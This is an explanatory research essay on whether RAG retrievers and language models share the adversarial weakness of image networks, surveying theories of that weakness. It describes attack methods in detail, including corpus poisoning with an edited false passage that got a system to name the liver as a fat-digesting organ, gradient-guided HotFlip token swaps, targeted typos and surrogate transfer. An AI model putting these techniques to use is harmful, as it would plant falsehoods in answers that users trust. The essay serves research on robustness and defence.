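# Do neural retrievers and language models inherit the adversarial vulnerability of deep networks?

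## What counts as an adversarial example for a search engine or a language model?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer to a question. Developers use RAG to tie answers to sources and to reduce the number of invented facts. In most RAG systems, both components are deep neural networks. A small, deliberate change to an input can often make such a network err where a person would not. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

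Papers on the security of RAG tend to treat adversarial vulnerability as inherited from deep networks. *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that the retriever and the language model are both "prone to inherit the adversarial vulnerabilities of neural networks". The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says in its introduction that many studies "have found" that neural search inherits a range of problems from deep networks, but later says only that the models are "likely to inherit" the adversarial kind. *Robust Information Retrieval* (2024), a conference tutorial by four of the same authors, makes the claim without qualification. Song and colleagues cite that tutorial for the retriever. For the language model, they cite work on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the text that the model reads, and on jailbreaks,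 where a user gets a model to disregard its safety training. An attacker can do either with a long and conspicuous text, so neither is obviously a case of the same weakness.

The literature uses "inherit" in several senses. According to *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), RAG systems inherit the vulnerabilities of language models because they are built on one, which is close to true by construction. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the vulnerability comes from the document collection, which an outsider can contaminate. The claim at issue here is more specific. It holds that retrievers and language models share a defect with image classifiers because all of them are deep networks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) starts from imperceptible changes to the inputs of computer vision systems and applies the idea directly to queries and documents. Whether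 the idea still holds there depends on how an adversarial example is defined for text.

### From a question to an answer

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and uses calculus to slightly adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error. With the weights held fixed, the same calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises a chosen score fastest. In work on adversarial examples, "gradient" usually means this direction.

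A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector of numbers called its embedding. Further layers mix these vectors so that each reflects its neighbours. The model uses the result to compute a probability for every token that might come next, adds one of these tokens to the text, and repeats.

A dense retriever uses an encoder network to turn the whole query *q* into a single vector, and another encoder (or the same one) to do this for each passage *d*. It scores each pair by the similarity of the two vectors, *s(q, d) = sim(E(q), E(d))*, where *sim* can be, for example, the dot product, and returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. Since the passage vectors do not depend on the query, the system can compute them in advance, which makes it practical to search millions of passages. Many search engines add a reranker,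 a slower network that processes the query and passage together and reorders the retriever's candidates. A reranker can relate individual words in the query to words in the passage, whereas a dense retriever compares only the two final vectors.

A question from the appendix to *The Silent Saboteur*, "What organ produces enzymes that can digest fats?", shows how a language model answers from retrieved passages. The collection holds 8.8 million passages gathered from the Bing search engine. The retriever embeds the question, compares it with the stored passage vectors and returns the top three passages. The standard set-up has no reranker. The system pastes the three passages into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction to use the retrieved context, and the language model answers "the pancreas". Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the whole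 process as *y = F(q, R(q, D), P)*, where *y* is the answer, *q* the question, *D* the collection, *R* the retriever, *P* the instruction and *F* the language model. An attacker who wants a different *y* can target any of the other terms.

Song and colleagues worked on *D*. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write a passage saying that the liver produces the fat-digesting enzymes. At first the passage ranked outside the top three. After they replaced several of its words, it entered the top three, and the language model answered that the pancreas and the liver both produce such enzymes.

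### The definition for a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and described them formally. For a classifier *f* that assigns an image *x* to its correct class, they looked for the smallest change *r*, measured by vector length, that makes *f(x + r)* a different class chosen beforehand. If any wrong class will do, the definition has three conditions: *r* is small, *f(x + r)* differs from *f(x)*, and the correct answer for *x + r* is the same as for *x*.

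In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, an average distortion of about 0.0065, on pixel values from 0 to 1, was enough to make a well-known image network of the time label a set of 64 photographs as ostriches. They took the small size of *r* as evidence that the third condition held, without checking the correct answer separately, because a tiny change to an image does not normally change what it depicts. More than a decade later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term this way and illustrates it with a picture of a panda that the network stops recognising.

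An adversarial change is also chosen deliberately. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as "intentionally worst-case perturbations", and an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues the year before shows why the choice matters. Their classifier got none of the adversarially changed images of handwritten digits right, but it still got 51% right when the images had random noise about sixteen times as strong, which left the digits hardly readable.

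Researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters by 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. These filters were neither image classifiers nor deep networks, so an adversarial example for a search engine need not depend on the depth of its model.

### The definition for text, rankings and answers

The expression *x + r* has no direct meaning for a sentence, which is altered by swapping, inserting or deleting tokens. Even a small edit can change the meaning, as when an added "not" reverses a statement. NIST therefore lists preserving meaning as an extra constraint for text. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) includes this constraint in its definition, counting an altered text only if the class changes and the text passes a test of similarity to the original. The test is usually another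 model, which can be wrong. If it passes a text whose meaning has changed, the attack has exposed a flaw in the test rather than in the classifier.

Human ratings do not always show whether an attack has preserved a sentence's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that annotators asked to rate "similarity" may give a high rating to two sentences that differ by a few words but mean different things. The paper sorts the constraints used in earlier attacks into four kinds: meaning, grammar, number of edits, and whether a reader would become suspicious.

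The liver passage shows how much hangs on this. Song and colleagues required the edited text to stay at least 97% similar to the original, and they measured similarity with the surrogate retriever that guided the attack, a network of the very type under suspicion. The accepted version mentions "the breakdown of dietary produces", which most readers would stumble over. (Three annotators were kinder, and gave the 17 successful factual examples that they rated an average of 4.49 out of 5 for document naturalness.)

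A ranking doesn't assign classes, so the condition on the output must also change. Take a query *q* and a document *d* outside the top *k*. An edited version *d′* is an adversarial example for the ranking if it says essentially what *d* said, is no more relevant to *q*, and enters the top *k*. An edit that pushes a document out of the top *k* without changing its meaning or making it less relevant also counts. So does a slight rewording of the query that expresses the same need but makes the top *k* worse. The liver passage meets the relevance condition because it was equally false and equally on topic before and after the edit.

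Researchers often measure the quality of a ranking with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the first ten results are ordered by relevance. They divide each relevant result's credit by the base-2 logarithm of one plus its position, add these values, and divide the sum by the highest possible total. With a single relevant passage, the score is 1 if the passage comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if below tenth.

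Liu and colleagues define robustness using scores of this type because users rarely look beyond the first few results. *R(T)* is a model's average score over a set of test queries *T*, counting only the top *K* results. The model is δ-robust if *|R(T) − R(T\*)| ≤ δ*, where *T\** is a changed test set and δ is the largest acceptable loss. For adversarial robustness, *T\** is the original set with adversarial documents injected.

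This is a useful measure of a search engine's condition, but it does not identify adversarial examples. If the liver passage replaces another useless passage in third place, the score does not change, even though the language model now reads a falsehood. Liu and colleagues describe the attacks as imperceptible changes to documents, but their inequality does not include that restriction, so a wholly new document can violate it too.

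With generated text, it also becomes unclear what counts as a changed output. Two answers can differ in every word and both be right, so a person or a model has to judge whether the substance has changed. "The pancreas and liver" is half right, and Song and colleagues present it as a manipulated answer. It is even harder to decide whether the correct answer has stayed the same. The organ that digests fats has not changed, but the model is instructed to use the context, which now names the liver.

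### Noise, edits and insertions

Studies of RAG attacks group together three different kinds of disturbance. One is natural noise, meaning the typos, synonyms and rephrasings that ordinary people produce. A misspelt query that fails to retrieve the right passage meets the conditions on output and meaning, but it is not adversarial in the sense of Goodfellow and colleagues because nobody looked for a misspelling that would cause the failure. Liu and colleagues classify query variations separately, as a question of performance on data unlike the training data. If accidental changes already cause errors, an attacker searching among changes of the same size will find some, but a model that handles random typos well may still fail on carefully chosen ones.

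The form of a change does not show whether it is an accident or an optimised edit. In a 2024 study by Cho and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues list among poisoning attacks, a genetic algorithm (a search procedure that breeds and selects variants) picks typos that look accidental.

A small optimised edit is the only disturbance that fits the formal definition as it stands, provided it preserves the text's meaning. There is an original text, its difference from the edited text can be measured, and the edit accounts for the change in output.

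In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds passages to the searched collection without changing any model. An added passage has no original, so it fits the definition of an adversarial example as a small change to an input only if the whole collection counts as the input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats the collection this way when it refers to "minimal perturbations of the knowledge base". One passage among 8.8 million is a tiny change to the collection, but the same passage makes up about a third of the evidence in the language model's prompt. A retriever that ranks an on-topic falsehood highly may also have made no mistake, since its job is to find text about the question.

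*The Silent Saboteur* combines an edit with an insertion, because the attacker may not alter existing documents and must add the edited passage as a new one. For factual questions, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o write false passages repeatedly until one ranked outside the top three, which implies that some drafts would have ranked in the top three without any editing. Inserting the edited and unedited passages in turn and comparing the results shows how the edit affects the retriever, and the formal definition applies to this comparison. Putting the unedited falsehood into the prompt shows whether the language model repeats it even without the edit. Comparing the system with and without the edited passage mixes the two effects.

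### Access, transfer and success rates

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, sometimes only in part. Song and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker sees the final answer and whether a document is among the top *k*, but not its rank.

A common way to attack a black-box model is to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target's observed results, and attack the surrogate with full access. This relies on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial input made for one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer from the start, but its success varied widely. Digits altered to mislead one of their six small models caused error rates between 2% and 87% in the others.

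Studies usually summarize an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Goals vary so much that rates from different studies are rarely comparable. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), for example, the planted passage is a plain instruction and the goal is to get a fixed reply.

| Work | An attempt succeeds when |
|---|---|
| *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* | the attack finds an adversarial version of a given input |
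| Liu and colleagues | a target document rises in the ranking for its query |
| *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* | the model answers "Yes" after one malicious text joins the collection, and did not before |
| Song and colleagues, retrieval | the edited passage enters the top three |
| Song and colleagues, generation | the answer changes as intended, given that the passage entered the top three |
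| Song and colleagues, overall | both of these happen |

Even within one experiment, the success rate depends on what counts as success. On factual questions with the language model LLaMA-3-8B, the attack by Song and colleagues has a success rate of 65% for retrieval, 69% for generation and 45% overall.

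## Why do small changes mislead deep networks?

Researchers still disagree about the answer. Even in February 2026, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* described earlier theories only as "attempts to explain the phenomenon". Three explanations have drawn the most attention: the way tiny changes add up across many inputs, patterns in the training data, and the way networks pack information into too few dimensions. We have reason to expect the same weakness in retrievers and language models if the cause is how networks learn, but not if it is some peculiarity of images.

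### The discovery on images

Before 2013, researchers generally assumed that a network that classified an image correctly would also classify very similar images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried, in every network. Random sampling around an image rarely finds such changes, so they compared adversarial images to the rational numbers: too rare to turn up in a test set, yet close to almost every image.

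Two of their own results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations with a strength of about 0.06, on pixel values from 0 to 1, caused error rates of only 6% to 8% when made for one network and tested on the other. When the researchers increased the strength to 0.1, the error rates rose to 43% for one network and 27% for the other, while random noise of that strength caused less than 3%. If adversarial images were accidents of a single training run, they should not fool a network trained on different images.

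The other awkward result was that a classifier with no hidden layers, which only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, was also vulnerable, as the early spam filters had been. An average distortion of 0.062 reduced its accuracy to zero, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers.

Depth can still increase a network's vulnerability, because each layer may magnify a change passed on by the layer before. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this magnification for each of eight layers in the network that had mistaken 64 photographs for ostriches. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives an overall limit of roughly 790,000. The actual magnification may be far smaller. A high limit doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a low one would rule them out.

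### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started with a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. It computes a score *s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ*, where *xᵢ* is an input value, such as a pixel's brightness, and *wᵢ* is its weight. If an attacker adds *ηᵢ* to each input *xᵢ*, the score changes by *w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ*.

If no input can change by more than ε, each term can contribute at most *ε|wᵢ|*, which it does when *ηᵢ* has size ε and the same sign as *wᵢ*. The largest possible shift is therefore *ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)*, which equals *εmn* if the weights have an average size *m*. For fixed ε and *m*, this shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, *n*.

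For example, a score might be the weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, where each weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and an attacker can change each input by 0.01. If every change is aligned with the sign of its weight, each adds 0.001 and the score rises by 1. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The aligned changes move the score about 32 times as far, even though each input changes by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be almost 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 input values.

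Goodfellow and colleagues argued that most deep networks are nearly linear because designers prefer components that make training easy. One popular component passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such components is piecewise linear, meaning that it behaves as a different linear function in each region of inputs.

If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker should be able to fool it in one step, without a long search, by moving each pixel by ε in the direction the gradient indicates. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. On the digits, with ε = 0.25, it caused a deep network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. On a large photograph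 classifier, a step equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record changed the classifier's label for their example photograph.

They also changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the adversarial direction. The network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range instead of appearing in isolated pockets. The direction of the changes also mattered in training. Adding random noise to the training images left the error rate on adversarial digits at 86% or more. Adversarial training, in which the network also trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels, reduced it to 17.9% in a larger version of the network.

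*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. If it held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same linear region. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear account. It does falsify the literal version, but small contributions could still accumulate across several regions if the slopes stayed roughly aligned, as the nearly straight lines suggest. However, the calculation doesn't explain why the slopes would stay aligned.

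The calculation also doesn't establish whether the shifted score is wrong. If a classifier's weights matched the rule that determines the right answer, any change large enough to flip the classification would also flip the right answer. An adversarial example therefore requires the network to be sensitive to input changes that don't affect the right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under a perturbation that looks, to a human, unrelated to the difference between the two digits.

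The linear account predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models with similar weights, which models trained for the same task tend to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by showing adversarial digits made for a deep network to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points in the input space. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour seems to account for much of the agreement, though the researchers accepted that it did not explain every shared mistake.

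The RBF network also shows the trade-off in giving up linearity. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits made for it, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. However, it generalises poorly, and the deeper variants that resisted perturbation were hard to train.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked to the data to explain why training makes a network sensitive to details that people ignore. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.

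They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, with an average of zero across images. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y · f(x)* is positive, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small change can reverse its link with the label. An example would be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs.

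Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes carry real information about the classes. For each training image, such as a photo of a dog, they picked a class at random, such as "cat". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then stored it under that label. A person looking at the resulting training set would have seen dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

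The new network learned to classify real images, which it should not have done if the changes were only quirks of the first classifier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

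An attack aimed at "cat" might add a trace of visible cat to the picture, which could explain this result. A second version of the experiment therefore gave every class a fixed false label, so that all dogs were labelled "cat". Any network that relied on the visible dog would then learn to call dogs cats and do badly on the test. Accuracy fell, but only to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so the network had learned something useful from the tiny changes alone.

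On this account, adversarial examples transfer because different networks pick up the same non-robust features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on falsely labelled images made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that had learned most from these images. Five designs make a small sample, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite a result by Preetum Nakkiran that supports this account. He constructed adversarial perturbations that did not transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that his result also shows that some adversarial examples do not come from non-robust features.

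All of this concerns supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features remain useful when the network learns in another way. They built sets of images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, as extracted from supervised networks. They then trained networks on them by three methods that need no labels:

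- contrastive learning, which brings the representations of two altered versions of the same image together;
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, which restores images from noise.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation to see what the network had learned. The score is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same learning method achieved with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.074 under contrastive learning, while robust features scored 0.880 and 0.775. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

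Adversarial examples also transferred easily between three different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. This undermines the idea that the features depend only on the data and that any learner would find them. Li and colleagues regard them as shortcuts specific to a training method. The result of the experiment with false labels still holds, since the features did predict the classes of new images.

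Li and colleagues also challenge a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images had seemed to produce a robust classifier. Under a stronger attack, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 12% for one such classifier and 0.23% for a network trained on rebuilt images by contrastive learning, so rebuilding the images was not enough to make these networks robust.

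Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small fragments of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on falsely labelled images, so that it would learn non-robust features, and tested it on images rebuilt to keep only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the network should have done no better than chance. On nine classes of photographs, where chance is 11%, it scored between 24% and 31%, and between 22% and 24% in a stricter version with fixed false labels. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the stricter version scored only 11% to 14%, so the overlap there is slight.

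### Features that share dimensions

A third account concerns features, which here are directions in the network's internal representation that each stand for some property of the input, such as "has wheels". Networks seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions cannot all be at right angles.

Two overlapping features are enough to show the effect. Let feature A have the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The network measures a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the representation with the feature's direction. If an input contains B at strength 0.5 and no A, the representation is (0.3, 0.4), so B alone makes the network measure A at 0.3. In two dimensions, two features can avoid this by being at right angles, but a third would have to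 overlap with at least one of them.

In general, the reading for feature *j* is *aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)*, where *aⱼ* is its true strength and the sum runs over all the other features. Few features are active in an ordinary input, so the sum stays small and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses it. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once. If 200 features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading for *j* by 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, with internal features in place of pixels, but it also explains why the network is sensitive to irrelevant directions, which the linear account did not.

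In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) first tested this on toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tried to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input, because networks pack in more features when few occur together. Under attacks designed for these models, vulnerability correlated almost perfectly with the number of features per dimension (about 0.99).

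Changing sparsity alters the data as well as the model, so this result alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also ran the test in the other direction, training the toy models on adversarial examples. At a given sparsity, these models ended up with fewer features per dimension. But they were often more robust than the drop in superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

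The evidence for real networks is less direct, since nobody can adjust superposition in them or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. These did better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, than on the ordinary one, which suggests that the adversarially trained versions have less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoders' features. At the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under an attack with many steps, but only to 128 under the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, so adversarial images do not always activate many more features.

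Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could recompute the right answer after every change to an input. Each input value was evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the most total evidence. This removes the usual guesswork about whether an altered input still belongs to its original class.

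In one experiment, a network had to pass the evidence through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes. The researchers used the overlaps between class directions to calculate which perturbation would shift the result most. They then ran a standard gradient attack that did not use this calculation. The cosine similarity between the predicted and discovered perturbations was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means identical directions. For random directions it was 0.

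When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the attack failed in all 1,000 attempts. The network learned directions at right angles to each other, and any perturbation that changed its answer also changed the correct answer. The network was linear throughout, so linearity alone was not enough to make it vulnerable.

Whether attacks transferred between two networks depended on how similarly the networks had arranged their features. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%. With a pattern of correlations across all classes, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

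Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, image classifiers related in design to language models. They measured how an attack changed the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when a bottleneck limited the ten classes to two dimensions, and 0.16 when it allowed ten. The tightest bottleneck also reduced accuracy on clean images from 89% to 59%, so that network doesn't represent ordinary networks well. In networks without a built-in bottleneck, stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

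In the toy models, superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. In real image networks, researchers have shown that adversarial training is associated with signs of less superposition, and that overlaps predict the side effects of attacks when the bottleneck is tight. They have not shown how much less vulnerable these networks would be without superposition. In the ten-dimensional networks, overlap predicted little of the attacks' structure, yet the attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

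### What carries over to text

The linear account only partly applies to text. It assumes an attacker can change thousands of values by amounts too small to notice, but swapping a token replaces its whole embedding, and an attacker can make only a few swaps before the text reads differently. The attacker's advantage over random change then comes from the number of possible combinations. If ten words in a sentence each have 50 acceptable substitutes, there are nearly 10¹⁷ versions, and the attacker must search through these discrete choices to find a harmful one.

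The other half of the account, that trained networks respond roughly linearly, does not depend on images. Language models and neural retrievers also learn by following gradients, and an attacker with access to the weights can use the gradient at a token's embedding to estimate the effect of replacing that token. In a dense retriever that scores by dot product, the score is exactly linear in the passage vector, though not in the passage's words.

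The definition of a non-robust feature isn't specific to images. Ilyas and colleagues leave open which changes the attacker may make, so the permitted changes could be synonym swaps that preserve meaning. Training for accuracy alone also encourages any network to use whatever patterns are predictive. The experiments on images cannot show whether text contains many predictive patterns that a harmless edit can reverse, so this has to be tested on text.

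Li and colleagues found that, with images, the features that mislead supervised networks lost most of their value under contrastive learning. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the same explanation holds for every part of a RAG system. A reranker usually trains on examples labelled as relevant or irrelevant, so it is most like the supervised classifiers in the original experiments. Dense retrievers commonly train by contrastive learning, and language models start by predicting the next token.

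Superposition is the easiest of the three explanations to extend to text, because its main premise concerns the size of the representation. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions in its main internal representation but must choose among more than 128,000 tokens. A dense retriever has to fit everything it records about a passage into a single vector. But the superposition experiments used continuous inputs, which an attacker could adjust freely. With text, an attacker can reach only the combinations of features that some sequence of tokens produces, and neither superposition paper tested how harmful those combinations are.

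The accounts also differ on whether an edit should transfer from a retriever to the language model in the same system. If transfer depends on similar weights or training methods, an edit optimised against one retriever should often work on another, but seldom on the language model. If it depends on feature geometry, and broadly similar text gives both networks similar geometry, the same edit could disturb both. To test this, researchers would need to optimise an edit against the retriever alone, keep the passage's meaning fixed, and check whether the language model's answer changes when it reads the edited passage instead of the original.

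## How can a small change be found when the input is text?

An attacker can brighten a pixel by any amount, but can only replace a token with another from the model's fixed vocabulary. Following the gradient can lead to a point between two token embeddings, which corresponds to no text. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack on RAG systems, calls replacing one token with another a "discrete jump in embedding space".

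The attacker has too many combinations of swaps to try them all, and so needs a way to predict, with little computation, which ones are worth trying.

### What one typo does to a word

Even a one-letter edit can greatly change the embeddings a model works with. BERT, a 2018 Google language model that many retrievers and rerankers build on, splits any word missing from its vocabulary into the longest pieces it can match, working from the left. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), BERT splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e". The embeddings of these pieces do not combine into anything like the embedding of "nature", partly because "nat" is a word with an unrelated meaning. In an example from *CharBERT* (2020), removing the *k* from "backhand" produces the tokens "b", "ach" and "and".

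A typo causes difficulty because it makes BERT split a word into pieces that have little to do with the word. Splitting alone is harmless, since BERT splits nearly 28% of nouns even when they are spelt correctly. BERT's later layers can sometimes recover the intended word from its pieces and the neighbouring words. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) notes that this is possible for some typos, but finds that typos are harder to handle in rare words and in the words that matter most to the question.

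The effect of a typo therefore depends greatly on its position. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested this on a version of BERT that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 92.9% on clean sentences, 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, and 69.0% with one typo in the word with the largest gradient. A typo in the word with the smallest gradient lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The difference between random and largest-gradient placement is the gap between natural noise and a deliberate perturbation of the same size. With seven or more typos per sentence, however, random placement did more damage than placement by gradient.

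Changing the tokeniser did not solve the problem. *Noisy Text Data* also tried splitting text only at spaces, or into short overlapping runs of letters, and BERT did even worse on misspelt text. A classifier that reads individual letters has a similar problem. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) examined how such a network represented words after one adversarial edit. When "local" became "loral", the nearest word was "moral", and when "talk" became "taln", it was "tall". They suggest that reading letters may even make a network more fragile, since every misspelling gets its own representation, which can be close to that of the wrong word.

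### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* is best known for its method of finding such edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradient to predict the effect of each possible swap, without moving the input along it. Let *e* be the embedding of the current token, *e′* the embedding of a candidate replacement, and *g* the gradient of the score with respect to *e*. The score can be anything the attacker wants to raise, such as a classifier's error. The estimate is then

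*change in score ≈ (e′ − e) · g*

This is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the slope at the current token stays the same all the way to the candidate. (Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote it in terms of one-hot vectors, lists with a 1 in the token's position and zeros elsewhere. The embedding version, which Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used, gives the same number.)

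The main benefit of the estimate is speed. Measuring the exact effect of every swap would mean running the model once for each candidate at each position. With the estimate, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and each candidate then requires only a dot product.

A toy example shows how the estimate works and how it can fail. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, *x* and *y*, and the score is *4x − x² + y*. The current token has the embedding (1, 1), so the score is 4. The gradient is (4 − 2*x*, 1), which at this point equals (2, 1). The attacker has three candidates:

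| Candidate | Embedding | New minus old | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1.5) | (2, 0.5) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (1.5, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 1.75 |
| C | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 |

For candidate A, the estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, the highest of the three. But the slope in the *x* direction falls to zero at *x* = 2 and is negative beyond it, so a jump to A loses most of the expected gain. The best choice is B, which is closer to the current token. The estimate was still useful because it ruled out C and put B second.

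Real networks are also nonlinear, and tokens can be far apart. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that this kind of approximation is most accurate near its starting point. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated ranking of token swaps with the true ranking in an attack on dense retrievers. The estimate identified the best token 9% of the time and placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than guessing at random among tens of thousands of tokens, but too unreliable to use without checking.

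Most later methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps. They run the model on each candidate, keep the swap with the best actual score, compute a new gradient and repeat. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) also explain this step by noting that the formula only approximates the retriever's output.

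The original attack did well even without a shortlist. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a network that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital *P* changed the network's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. The attack changed 4.18% of a story's characters on average and succeeded on more than 90% of stories, even when success required the network to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. People's median accuracy on the altered stories was 85.7%, close to their 87.5% on the originals.

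Adversarial examples were much harder to find by replacing whole words. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With at most two replacements per sentence, they found just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. They concluded that such examples posed less of a threat to word-level models.

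### Searching without gradients

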